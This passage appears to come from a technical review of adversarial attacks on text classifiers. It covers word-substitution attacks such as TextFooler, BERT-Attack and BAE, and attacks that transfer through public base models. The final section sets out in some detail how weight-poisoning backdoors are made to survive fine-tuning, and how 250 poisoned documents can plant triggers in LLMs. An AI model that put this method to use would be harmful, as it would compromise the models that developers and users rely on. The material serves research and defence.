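No permitted word takes the probability below 0.5, so TextFooler keeps "wondrous", which lowers it the most, and moves on to "gripping". Suppose replacing "gripping" with "compelling" gives 0.55, with "absorbing" 0.46 and with "grasping" 0.31. The last two reverse the label. When several words succeed, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, say "absorbing", and stops.

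The result is "A absorbing story with wondrous acting", which the classifier labels negative. "A" should be "An", but the attack never changes words such as "a". The attack needed 13 queries: one for the original, six for the deletions and six for the replacements.

### Results on BERT in 2019

For each task, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate BERT model and attacked 1,000 test texts. MR is a set of single sentences from film reviews.

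| Texts | Average length in words | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

On MR, TextFooler reversed about 87% of BERT's correct predictions by changing around three words in a 20-word sentence. Most of this effect came from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%.

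BERT was still harder to fool than older networks. On MR, the accuracy of a recurrent network that took whole words as input fell from 80.7% to 3.1%. A similar network had been more robust than BERT to Pruthi and colleagues' typos, but a near-synonym, unlike a misspelling, usually has its own embedding.

The altered texts were fairly specific to the model under attack. The recurrent network correctly labelled 85.1% of the IMDB reviews that fooled BERT. For SNLI, the other two models labelled between 55% and 58% correctly. An attacker who cannot query the real classifier and practises on a substitute would do much worse than the attacks in the table, at least on film reviews.

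### Replacements from a language model

TextFooler starts with the same list of near-synonyms for a word whatever sentence it appears in. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a second copy of BERT, which has not been fine-tuned, to find replacements that fit the context. The attack ranks words by hiding each one in turn, then gives the intact sentence to the second copy and takes the most probable tokens at each position.

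Li and colleagues leave the word visible at this stage. If they hid the last word of "I like the cat", the model could predict "dog" as readily as "cat". Leaving it visible favours related words and lets one run of the model supply candidates for the whole sentence. When the tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, the attack combines the predictions for the pieces and ranks the combinations by how natural they are. In sentiment tasks it also removes opposites, because BERT can predict either "good" or "bad" in the same position.

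BERT-Attack lowered accuracy slightly more than TextFooler did, with fewer word changes and queries. On IMDB it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words, with 454 queries per review. On AG News it reduced accuracy to 10.6% by changing 15.4% of the words.

BAE, another attack from 2020, hides the word before using BERT to generate replacements. In "the acting was ___", both "superb" and "dreadful" are fluent, so BAE relies on a strict sentence-similarity limit to remove words like "dreadful". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) tested both attacks on BERT with the published settings, which require a minimum similarity of 0.936 for BAE and 0.2 for BERT-Attack. On AG News, BAE succeeded against 14.3% of texts and BERT-Attack against 79.4%.

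A2T, from 2021, ranks words by the gradient of the loss rather than by deleting or hiding them one by one, which makes it a white-box attack like HotFlip. Like TextFooler, it takes its replacements from counter-fitted embeddings. It checks the result with a DistilBERT model trained to measure how similar two sentences are.

### Genetic search

All these attacks are greedy, meaning they settle one word before moving to the next. In the worked example, "wondrous" was the best single change, but "splendid" together with a replacement for "gripping" might have been a better pair. A genetic algorithm keeps many partial solutions and combines them.

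*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents an attack of this type called GAversary. Each solution is a list of positions and replacement words. To change a solution, the program picks a word at random, skipping very common ones. It then finds words whose embeddings suit the four words on either side, and keeps the one that pushes the prediction furthest towards the wrong label. The program also combines pairs of solutions, tending to select those that have brought the classifier close to an error, and takes each replacement from either parent with equal probability. The search stops when the label changes or after a fixed number of rounds.

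| Classifier and texts | Clean accuracy | Under BAE | Under A2T | Under GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MR | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
| BERT, MR | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| BERT, AG News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

GAversary's best result, the 5.8%, was on an older type of network that looks at short runs of words. It changed 21.4% of the words in that test, compared with 12.9% for BAE, and in some other tests it changed nearly twice as many as BAE. It also has no limits on part of speech or sentence similarity. Part of its advantage must come from this extra freedom, but the comparison cannot show how much.

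Singh and colleagues did not test TextFooler. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on MR and 12.5% on AG News, well below the accuracies under GAversary, and it changed fewer words on MR. The classifiers and settings were not identical, but these results are no evidence that genetic search is more effective than TextFooler's greedy search from 2019.

Jin and colleagues had reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for an earlier genetic attack, but TextFooler also allowed less similar words. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) compared search methods under the same constraints and found that the choice of constraints affected success rates far more than the choice of search. Under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded against 95.0% of MR sentences and TextFooler's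 greedy search against 91.1%, though the genetic search needed over 3,000 queries per sentence instead of 77. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints, the success rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%.

### How many replacements are synonyms

Papers on these attacks usually describe the replacements as synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022) tested that description in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* They began with PWWS, which takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. WordNet has several entries for "recommend". For the sense in "I highly recommend it", the synonym is "commend". For the sense in which a travel agent recommends that people stay at home, the synonyms include "urge". PWWS puts the synonyms from every entry on one list, so it can change "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it".

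Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news articles. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, while 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. A program determined the sense of each original word. Its mistakes may have inflated the number of mismatches, but they are unlikely to account for three quarters of the replacements.

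Attacks that do not use WordNet start with even fewer true synonyms. Chiang and Lee took the 30 best candidates for each word from three sources and counted how many were WordNet synonyms in the right sense. The average per word was 0.22 for counter-fitted embeddings, 0.14 for BERT with the word visible and 0.08 for BERT with the word hidden. WordNet is a strict standard because some acceptable replacements are not listed as synonyms, and nobody rated the remaining candidates. The counts still show that an attack depends heavily on its constraints to remove unsuitable words.

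The constraints do this poorly. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity in counter-fitted embeddings separated synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, as those embeddings were designed to do, but was little better than chance at separating synonyms in the right sense from synonyms in the wrong one. The sentence encoder was even less discriminating. Replacing words with their opposites lowered its score about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even after ten replacements with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, while many attacks set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower.

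A likely reason is that the encoder compares texts that share most of their words, and it gives any such pair a high score. The search compounds the problem by favouring words that change the review's meaning. Suppose 5 of the 50 candidates for "superb" make the review less favourable and still pass every check. A good classifier will respond most strongly to those five, so an attack that looks for the biggest change in probability will tend to choose one of them.

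### Whether readers still see the same text

Jin and colleagues had asked people to evaluate their altered texts and found few problems. Two judges per task gave the original and the altered version the same label for 92% of 100 MR sentences and 85% of 100 SNLI pairs. The MR sentences came from the attack on the recurrent network, which needed slightly fewer changes than the attack on BERT. Jin and colleagues also listed some failures. In one, "testify" replaced the verb "show" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. In another, "a kid is running" became "a girl is running", which no longer follows from a sentence about a kid.

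Morris and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had asked the wrong question, because people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. They showed crowd workers the original and altered texts with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten workers rated each pair. TextFooler's texts scored 3.28 on average and the earlier genetic attack's 2.70, both below the 4 that they required. In one case, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

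They also ran LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, on the texts. It found more errors in half of TextFooler's altered texts than in the originals. Some were errors that people seldom make, such as "can't compares", which appeared more than ten times as often in the altered texts.

For each of four attacks on BERT, Hauser and colleagues had ten workers judge 100 individual replacements in their surrounding text. The workers rated whether each replacement preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". A replacement counted as valid if its average score was above 5. For TextFooler, 24% of replacements were valid.

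An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every replacement was. If q is the share of valid replacements and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words, they estimated

$$P(\text{valid attack})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,q^i$$

If each word substitution independently has a 24% chance of being valid, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance of being valid. Across all the attacks, an estimated 4% or so were valid for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, so Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

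The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that it therefore overestimates how many attacks are valid, since readers would be even less likely to accept several changes together. But valid replacements may cluster in texts whose words have many close synonyms. In the extreme case, where the replacements in any one text are all valid or all invalid, 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid instead of 4%, so most would still be invalid.

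A bigger problem is that a change of meaning need not change the label. Changing "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a news story about Congress makes the story inaccurate but doesn't change its topic. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) used nine attacks to alter film, restaurant and business reviews until each review fooled a DistilBERT classifier. To measure labels directly, they then asked 378 people to label altered and unaltered reviews as positive or negative. Each person saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, and never two versions of the same review.

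People agreed with the dataset's label for 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. However, readers also disagreed with the label for 11% of the unaltered texts, so the attacks seem to account for about 17 points of the 28. The results for individual attacks varied much more than the average suggests:

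| Attack | Single replacements that preserve meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Altered reviews that people labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order. Readers are close to guessing when they label BAE's reviews, so a classifier that changes its label has hardly made a mistake. People labelled TextFooler's reviews about as accurately as unaltered ones, and the small gap was not statistically significant, yet DistilBERT had misclassified every one of them. Most of its errors on these reviews must therefore be real, even though the replacements were often clumsy.

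Word counts from Hauser and colleagues suggest why the classifiers failed. In AG News, the words that TextFooler replaced occurred a median of 736 times in the training texts, and their replacements a median of 18 times. The original word was most typical of the correct topic in 67% of cases and the replacement in 25%, the rate expected by chance with four topics. TextFooler replaces familiar cues for the correct topic with words that the classifier has learned little about or associates with another topic.

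### Stricter constraints and lower success rates

If weak constraints let bad replacements through, tightening them should give a fairer measure. Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7 as the minimum word similarity, but Morris and colleagues and Hauser and colleagues both describe the attack as using 0.5. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate pairs of words and sentences at different levels of similarity. They used the ratings to raise the minimum to 0.9 for words and to 0.98 for sentences, measured with a different encoder. They also rejected any change in which LanguageTool found a new error.

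| BERT fine-tuned on | Success rate, original constraints | Success rate, stricter constraints | Meaning score before | Meaning score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

For a classifier with 86% accuracy on unaltered MR inputs, tightening the limits on word substitutions raised accuracy under attack from 12% to 77%. The word similarity limit had the largest effect. Removing it while keeping the others raised the attack's success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by only one percentage point.

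Hauser and colleagues traced much of TextFooler's success to a detail in how it checks sentence similarity. The text of the TextFooler paper describes comparing each new version with the original sentence, but its algorithm compares each one with the version just before it. If each version has a similarity of 0.9 to the previous one, the sentence can drift far from the original without breaking a limit of 0.88. When Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original and kept the same limits, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

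Low success rates under strict constraints are also biased, because the constraints exclude good replacements as well as bad ones. Hauser and colleagues found that workers had accepted many word pairs that score below 0.9, so the attacker in Morris and colleagues' test lacked some legitimate options. Strict constraints also favour changes between forms of one word, such as "film" to "films", because the embeddings of these forms are often more similar than those of true synonyms. Chiang and Lee noticed that many of these changes are ungrammatical and that LanguageTool misses them. When they put an average of 4.4 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct texts, LanguageTool found about one error per text.

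The 10% success rate covers only single-word swaps under one set of automatic rules, not rephrasings of whole sentences, so an attacker might succeed more often while still preserving the meaning. Even within these limits, BERT made a clear error. It classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but as positive when "film" was changed to "films".

### Attackers who can tolerate bad prose

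Someone who wants to get a text past a filter may not care whether readers find it natural. Morris and colleagues mention people who distribute illegal copies of documents, whose customers know the file has been altered and do not mind as long as they can understand it. For such an attacker, "A absorbing story with wondrous acting" is good enough, and the high success rates under loose constraints are the relevant ones, provided the text still serves the attacker's purpose.

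Dyrmishi and colleagues take the opposite view. Fake news, phishing emails and hate speech must still affect people after passing the filter, and a reader may distrust an email that claims to be from a bank if its vocabulary is strange. Their participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be the work of a computer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of a student who submits a plagiarised essay, which must be grammatical to avoid suspicion. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out that a grammar checker can easily detect ungrammatical examples.

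The two views concern different attackers, and both kinds exist. Both need their message to keep its effect. Getting an abusive comment past the filter is pointless if it no longer insults anyone, so texts like BAE's, which leave readers unsure of the label, are of little use even to an attacker who doesn't care about style.

Unnatural prose is also a less reliable warning sign than the 60.3% figure might suggest. Morris and colleagues showed people both original MR sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler with its original, loose constraints. People identified 57% of the altered sentences but also thought that 19% of the originals came from a computer, so a moderator who deleted everything that looked altered would have missed many attacks and removed some genuine sentences.

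## What a fine-tuned model inherits from its public base model

Most of the attacks described so far require querying the target classifier or reading its weights. Transfer learning may give attackers another route, because many developers start from the same few base models, such as BERT, which anyone can download and study without the developers noticing. It is less clear whether this access makes the finished classifiers easier to manipulate, because pre-training also makes them more reliable on unfamiliar text.

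### Pre-training and natural shift

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of texts and tested them on another. One experiment paired IMDB's full-length reviews by ordinary viewers with SST-2's short sentences from professional critics. The older networks they tested start from public word embeddings (word2vec or GloVe), while BERT and RoBERTa start with the whole network pre-trained.

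| Classifier | IMDB to IMDB | IMDB to SST-2 | SST-2 to SST-2 | SST-2 to IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts only | 85.9% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Recurrent network, word2vec | 89.9% | 63.7% | 87.5% | 78.0% |
| Convolutional network, GloVe | 91.0% | 80.0% | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| BERT (base) | 91.8% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 87.5% |
| RoBERTa | 94.3% | 91.0% | 95.6% | 92.8% |

When trained on IMDB reviews and tested on other IMDB reviews, BERT was less than one point ahead of the convolutional network. On SST-2, its lead was nearly eight points. The difference between models was larger still in judging how similar two sentences are. A recurrent network trained on headlines had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of other headlines, but −0.02 on sentence pairs from a different news source. RoBERTa's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.76 in the same comparison.

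Pre-training mattered less when the change was mild. Five of the seven older models lost two points or less when the reviews changed from American restaurants to Japanese ones.

Pre-trained models were also better at detecting text unrelated to their task. Hendrycks and colleagues tested SST-2 classifiers on material such as newsgroup posts, treating low confidence as a warning. When they set the threshold to catch 95% of the unrelated texts, the warning also flagged an average of 92% of ordinary film sentences for the recurrent network with word2vec and 33% for BERT.

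The amount of pre-training text cannot explain these results, since GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied text and the training objective may both contribute. However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training, because BERT's architecture also differs from that of the older networks.

Hendrycks and colleagues' results also don't cover deliberate attacks. They left out adversarial examples because they considered them often remote from real use. All their test texts came from people who were not trying to fool the classifier, and a model that does better on such texts can still be easier for an attacker to fool. In Pruthi and colleagues' tests with misspellings, for example, BERT was more accurate than a word-only network on unaltered text, but not once the attacker changed a character.

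### Attacking a private classifier through its base model

A classifier built by transfer learning has a part that the attacker can download and a part that the attacker cannot see. If g is the base model, which turns a text into numbers, and h is the private part that turns those numbers into a label, then

$$f(x)=h(g(x))$$

Suppose the developer leaves the public base model g unchanged and trains only a classifier h on its output. An attacker can then compute g(x) for any text x. If an altered spam message x′ produces nearly the same numbers as a harmless message z, h will usually give both the same label, whatever its weights are. The attacker can therefore search for x′ without querying the deployed system. Fine-tuning replaces g with a private version, so the attack works only to the extent that the private version still resembles the public one.

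Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, tested attacks of this type, mainly on fake news detectors. Their attacker knew which public model a detector started from and could see the detector's output probabilities, but did not have its weights or training data.

One detector was a recurrent network built on GloVe embeddings. Pal and Tople sent it single words and scored each word by the difference between its probabilities of being fake and real news. A word with probabilities of 0.9 for fake and 0.1 for real scored 0.8 for "fake". Scoring all 43,348 words in the vocabulary would have taken too many queries, so they scored 1,000 and trained a small model to predict the other scores from the words' GloVe embeddings. They could then replace words that suggested one class with GloVe neighbours that suggested the other, without querying the detector again.

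Replacing up to 20% of the words made the detector classify 89.3% of the real articles as fake and 70.5% of the fake ones as real. The same method reversed about 95% of labels on IMDB reviews. But some replacements damaged the text badly. In one review, "terrible plot" became "unspeakable assassination", so some labels may have flipped because the meaning changed.

Sharing a public model made the detector much easier to copy, but fine-tuning the embeddings removed most of that advantage. With 1,000 scored words, the small model was 89.3% accurate on the remaining words when the detector used GloVe unchanged, 62.4% when the developer had fine-tuned the embeddings, and 52.5% when the detector had started from random ones.

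But the attack did better against the fine-tuned detector. When GloVe stayed unchanged, it reversed only 75.3% of the labels on real articles and 54.1% on fake ones. Pal and Tople explain that their altered texts rely mainly on the words the classifier has learned to treat as important. On this account, the public embeddings reduced the number of queries, while much of the attack's remaining success came from shortcuts in the detector's own training data.

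Pal and Tople nevertheless conclude that transfer learning makes classifiers more susceptible to attack. They base this on published success rates for attacks on other film-review classifiers, but those classifiers had different designs and the attackers had different capabilities. One of those attacks, which needed unlimited queries, succeeded 97% of the time, about as often as theirs. A fair test would attack two classifiers that differ only in whether they use a public model.

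The word-score attack did not work on a detector built on BERT. Pal and Tople had more success shortening articles, which reduced accuracy on 100 real articles from around 90% to 12%. In the training data, 72% of the real articles reached BERT's 512-token limit, compared with 45% of the fake ones, so the detector had learned to treat short articles as fake. This link between length and label comes from the dataset, so a classifier with no public base model could have learned it too.

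Their last attack did use the public BERT. They copied sentences from a real article into 100 fake ones, which moved BERT's representation of the fake articles towards that of the real one, and the detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 61%. The result is hard to interpret because genuine news sentences might make a fake article look more genuine to any detector. The developer's copy of BERT had also changed very little, since Pal and Tople fine-tuned it at about a twentieth of a typical learning rate. When they raised the rate a thousandfold to make the copy less like the public model, accuracy on unmanipulated inputs dropped from 92% to 70%.

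### Which altered texts carry over

An attacker can also build a complete substitute classifier, find texts that fool it, and hope they fool the real one too. The share that do is called the transfer rate. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured it between 63 models on AG News and MR's film-review sentences. They attacked each model with PWWS (the WordNet-based attack) and a genetic search.

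To find out what determines the transfer rate, they trained two copies of a model from different random starting weights and measured how well attacks on one copy worked on the other. They then changed one property of the substitute at a time. With PWWS on AG News, changing how text was split into tokens lowered the transfer rate by 28.6 percentage points, changing the architecture by 19.7, the word embeddings by 8.5 and the number of layers by 6.6. With the genetic attack, the changes ranked in the same order on both datasets, but none lowered the rate by more than 5 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the attack.

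An attacker who knows the base model gets all four properties right at once. The table shows average transfer rates for PWWS on AG News. "BERT family" means classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa or ALBERT (a more compact relative of BERT).

| Texts that fooled | Also fooled a recurrent network | Also fooled a convolutional network | Also fooled the BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recurrent network | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
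| A convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| The BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

An attacker is roughly twice as likely to fool a BERT-type classifier when using a substitute model from the same family. The ELMo networks are a clearer case of a shared base because they were all built on the same pre-trained model. Texts that fooled one ELMo network fooled another 67.9% of the time, while texts made for other kinds of model fooled ELMo networks 30.0% to 40.8% of the time.

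The table also shows that texts made to fool older networks seldom fooled BERT. Yuan and colleagues think this is partly because BERT spreads its attention over more of the words, so changing a few has less effect. This protects a BERT classifier only against attackers who make their texts using a poor substitute for it, such as an older network.

Attackers who do not know the base model can attack several substitutes together. Yuan and colleagues used six models to find word replacement rules that usually push a prediction towards the wrong label. With no queries to the target and at most 30% of the words changed, these rules succeeded on 33.0% of AG News texts against the BERT family. The PWWS attack needed 178 queries per text to reach 33.2%. On MR, the rules succeeded on 58.3% of texts and PWWS on 78.5%. Some of the rules' successes are not clear errors by the classifier, because the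 rules include changes such as "average" to "mediocre" in positive reviews.

The models in these tests shared labelled training texts as well as base models. When Yuan and colleagues built replacement rules from word counts in those texts, without using any model, the rules still succeeded against 19.7% of AG News texts and 45.1% of MR sentences on the BERT family. An attacker may not have a private classifier's training data, and would then probably see lower transfer rates than those in the table.

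### Triggers and shared embeddings

Universal triggers, the short strings that cause errors on many inputs, allow a more controlled test. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) changes only the embeddings, keeping the network and training data the same. It compares random embeddings with three public ones, used without fine-tuning: GloVe, fastText and the output of BERT's last layer. The table shows how often a three-word trigger made these classifiers call a positive review negative.

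| Dataset and network | Random embeddings | GloVe | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, recurrent | 53% | 43% | 85% | 43% |
| SST-2, convolutional | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| SST-2, self-attention | 43% | 100% | 100% | 16% |
| Yelp, recurrent | 55% | 81% | 58% | 16% |
| Yelp, convolutional | 100% | 91% | 100% | 24% |
| Yelp, self-attention | 15% | 97% | 98% | 10% |

Public word embeddings made the self-attention networks far easier to fool on both sets of reviews, but had mixed effects on the other networks. BERT's output lowered the triggers' success rate in every row, and also on AG News, where triggers worked on at most 4% of texts for the BERT-based classifiers. Pre-training can therefore make a classifier easier or harder to fool, depending on what the developer takes from the public model. However, the BERT-based classifiers also have twelve layers that the others lack,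 so their advantage may not come from pre-training alone.

Li and colleagues next tested triggers found on one classifier against others. Because some classifiers are harder to fool, they divided each trigger's success rate by that of a trigger found on the target itself. On Yelp, a trigger found on the recurrent network with GloVe embeddings was 73% as effective as the target's own trigger against the self-attention network with the same embeddings. It had no effect on the self-attention network with fastText embeddings.

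The pattern was weaker on SST-2. Triggers found with GloVe or fastText were 70% to 100% as effective on networks that used the other embeddings, which suggests they exploited cues in the reviews as well as in the embeddings. Triggers from a BERT-based classifier transferred well to other BERT-based classifiers but poorly to the others. Even triggers found on a BERT-based classifier itself rarely worked on it, so a high relative score for these classifiers can still mean few errors.

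Li and colleagues kept the public embeddings fixed to study them separately from the training data. A developer who fine-tunes the whole network would share less with the attacker.

### Adding a fine-tuning stage

Developers with few labeled examples sometimes fine-tune a base model on a larger, related dataset before fine-tuning it on their own. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra stage makes a classifier easier to attack. The tests used ten models, from BERT and the smallest GPT-2 to Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights. The models had to detect hate speech, political bias and gender bias, and each task had two classes of equal size.

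For each target task, they fine-tuned one copy of the model directly on 600 labelled examples. They fine-tuned a second copy on 12,000 examples from one of the other two tasks and then on the same 600. They attacked both copies with TextFooler and with A2T, the faster white-box attack, using test sets of 1,000 texts. This gave twelve comparisons per model: three target tasks, two possible intermediate tasks for each, and two attacks.

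GPT-2's results for gender bias show how accuracy and robustness can move in opposite directions. The extra stage raised clean accuracy from 0.763 to 0.791 but also raised the average attack success rate from 0.397 to 0.478. Accuracy under attack fell from 0.460 to 0.413. For every 1,000 texts, the classifier got 28 more right when nobody interfered and 47 fewer right under attack. (The paper's text assigns this result to hate speech, but its table gives it for gender bias. For hate speech, attack success hardly changed, from 0.463 to 0.472.)

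The two attacks differed greatly, which the averages do not show. When the intermediate task was political bias, A2T's success rate against GPT-2 on gender bias rose from 16.4% to 29.8%, while TextFooler's rose from 63.0% to 70.8%. Turbal and colleagues report such changes as percentages of the starting value, so A2T's rise of 13 percentage points appears as an increase of about 82%.

| Model | How fine-tuned | Comparisons, out of 12, in which attacks succeeded more often after the extra stage |
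|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All weights | 10 |
| GPT-2 medium | All weights | 11 |
| GPT-2 large | All weights | 6 |
| BERT | All weights | 11 |
| BERT large | All weights | 9 |
| RoBERTa | All weights | 12 |
| RoBERTa large | All weights | 8 |
| GPT-2 XL | LoRA | 9 |
| Gemma 2B | LoRA | 7 |
| Phi-2 | LoRA | 5 |

Attack success rose in 88 of the 120 comparisons. Some of the increases are too small to mean much, since a success rate near 45% on about 780 correctly classified texts has a margin of error of 3.5 points. But the direction is fairly consistent, especially for models that had all their weights fine-tuned. Averaged over the attacks and intermediate tasks, the extra stage raised both clean accuracy and attack success in 18 of the 30 combinations of model and target task, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have counted all 18 as improvements.

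LoRA, which trains a small correction and leaves the base weights unchanged, gave mixed results. For political bias, the average attack success rate fell from 0.591 to 0.513 for Phi-2 and from 0.677 to 0.587 for Gemma. For hate speech, Gemma's rate rose from 0.426 to 0.499. Turbal and colleagues used LoRA only for the three largest models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size.

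They also conclude that larger models in a family suffer less from the extra stage, but there are clear exceptions. For political bias, attack success against RoBERTa large rose by a third, from 0.355 to 0.474, more than it did against the smaller RoBERTa. GPT-2 medium also did worse than GPT-2 on that task, with attack success rising from 0.350 to 0.445.

Turbal and colleagues mention forgetting and shortcuts as possible causes of the increase but did not test either. For example, a detector of political bias may learn to rely on names that have nothing to do with gender bias, and 600 further examples may be too few to undo that reliance. Every copy in the study had already been pre-trained, so the results concern an additional round of fine-tuning and do not show whether a pre-trained classifier is easier to attack than one trained from scratch.

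### Poisoned base models

The weaknesses described so far are accidental, but an attacker can also publish a base model with a deliberate one, called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen.

Fine-tuning might be expected to erase such a backdoor, because it changes the weights after the attacker has lost control of them. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, found a way to make it survive. Their attacker wanted any sentence containing a rare string such as "cf" to come out as positive. Let L_P be the loss on sentences with the trigger, which is low when the model labels them positive, and let L_FT be the loss that the developer will later reduce. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η changes the attacker's loss by approximately

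$$\Delta L_P\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_P\cdot\nabla L_{FT}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, fine-tuning makes the backdoor stronger. If they point in opposite directions, each step weakens it. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned weights to minimise

$$L_P+\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\nabla L_P\cdot\nabla L_{FT}\big)$$

where λ sets how heavily the second term penalises a conflict between the gradients. This favours weights from which the developer's own training will not undo the attack.

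They also replaced the embedding of the trigger "cf" with the average embedding of ten words that strongly suggest a positive review. Because "cf" rarely appears in the developer's training texts, fine-tuning barely changes its new embedding.

The attacker does not control the fine-tuning and may not have the developer's data, so Kurita and colleagues also tried preparing the weights with other reviews. In each case, they then fine-tuned BERT normally on SST-2 and inserted one trigger into each negative test sentence.

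| Reviews used for poisoning | Method | Clean accuracy | Negative sentences labelled positive with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No poisoning | 92.9% | 4.2% |
| SST-2 | Penalty and new embedding | 92.3% | 100% |
| IMDB | Ordinary training on texts with triggers | 83.1% | 14.5% |
| IMDB | Penalty only | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| IMDB | Penalty and new embedding | 92.2% | 100% |
| Yelp | Ordinary training on texts with triggers | 90.8% | 100% |
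| Yelp | Penalty and new embedding | 92.3% | 100% |

With the full method, clean accuracy was less than one point below that of an unpoisoned model, so an ordinary test would not make the developer suspicious. The attacker needs no search or queries. In one example, adding "cf" to a sentence about a "lifeless movie" raised the probability of a positive label from 0.10% to 100%.

For the attack to work, the attacker must guess the kind of task the developer will fine-tune the model for, since Kurita and colleagues prepared the weights with data suited to sentiment classification, spam filtering or toxic comment detection. The developer must also download the attacker's copy. Kurita and colleagues suggest that an attacker could pretend to offer a mirror of a well-known model, or a model specialised for a particular field.

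A backdoor's location in the network may also affect whether it survives fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argues that fine-tuning can erase a backdoor in the higher layers, so it places the backdoor in the first layers, which ordinary fine-tuning disturbs less.

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model's weights may still be able to publish web pages that its developers later collect as training text. Researchers had usually assumed that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be a huge amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pre-training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

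Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger, and several hundred random tokens, in that order. The documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens.

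Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the number of documents when they continued training a 6.9-billion-weight model so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

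Taking weights directly from their original publisher protects a developer against Kurita and colleagues' attack, but not against poisoned pages that the publisher collected by mistake. It is uncertain whether 250 such pages could control a text classifier, because Souly and colleagues measured what the models wrote, not how classifiers later fine-tuned from them labelled texts. When they continued pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened. The rate varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

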